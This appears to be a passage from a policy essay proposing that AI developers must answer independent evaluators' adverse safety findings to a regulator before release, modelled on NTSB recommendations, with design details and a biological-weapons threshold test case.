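Charnock and colleagues recommend part of this. In their plan, developers would publish their reasons for declining an evaluator's recommendations, and unresolved concerns would go to the company's board. The most serious ones would later go to a government body. But the plan would be voluntary at first, and they don't propose delaying a release until there is an answer.

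US transport safety has a similar rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. When it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must respond in writing within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal. This lets the board influence policy without the power to make it. The comparison is imperfect because the Secretary, unlike an AI developer, doesn't stand to profit from refusing.

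This approach would require much less of evaluators than a rule that let them block a release. Their finding would have to be serious enough to deserve an answer, but not conclusive. A false alarm would mean a letter and a short delay for the developer. The regulator would also need fewer staff than a licensing office, because it would examine only disputed releases.

The details would decide whether it worked. Four matter most:

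- **A clear trigger.** The evaluator should have to state whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise it could avoid trouble by reporting "some concerns", and the developer could reply that there was nothing to answer.
- **A wait before release.** If the developer could send its reasons on launch day, the regulator would be reviewing a decision that had already taken effect.
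- **A power to say no.** Without one, the developer would still have the last word and would merely have to write it down. The record could help in a later lawsuit, but lawyers would soon learn to write reasons that sounded careful and committed the company to nothing.
- **A standard of review.** If the regulator had to accept any reasonable explanation, developers would nearly always win. If it could decide the question afresh, the rule would work like a licence for disputed models.

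The wait could easily be too long. At the pace of OpenAI's recent flagship releases, a review of 15 business days would take up roughly a third of a model's time as the flagship. Evaluators working inside the company could shorten the delay by reporting problems during training. The law could also set a firm deadline for the regulator, after which the developer could go ahead. That would bring back the weakness of any blocking power, but the regulator would have far fewer cases to review.

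The rule would also give developers a new reason to avoid critical evaluators, because an adverse finding would now delay them. There is already a danger under the FRONTIER Act that developers will shop for a lenient verifier, and this rule would increase it. The state would have to assign the evaluators, or at least stop developers from replacing one during a dispute.

In the test case, the evaluator would report that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. The developer would write to the regulator, arguing that the other steps were as hard as ever and that the trial was too small to prove much. The regulator could then ask why the threshold should require help with every step, and what result would have changed the developer's mind. If the developer couldn't name one, its objection to the size of the trial would look like an excuse.

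If the law set a limit of ten percentage points, the regulator could also check the developer's reasons against it. The trial suggests the gain is probably above that limit, so the developer would need new evidence or a better safeguard. Without a legal limit, the regulator could still ask whether the developer had applied its own threshold consistently, but would find it harder to reject a careful argument that one step isn't enough. The developer might decide that blocking the model's help with that step would be quicker than defending it.
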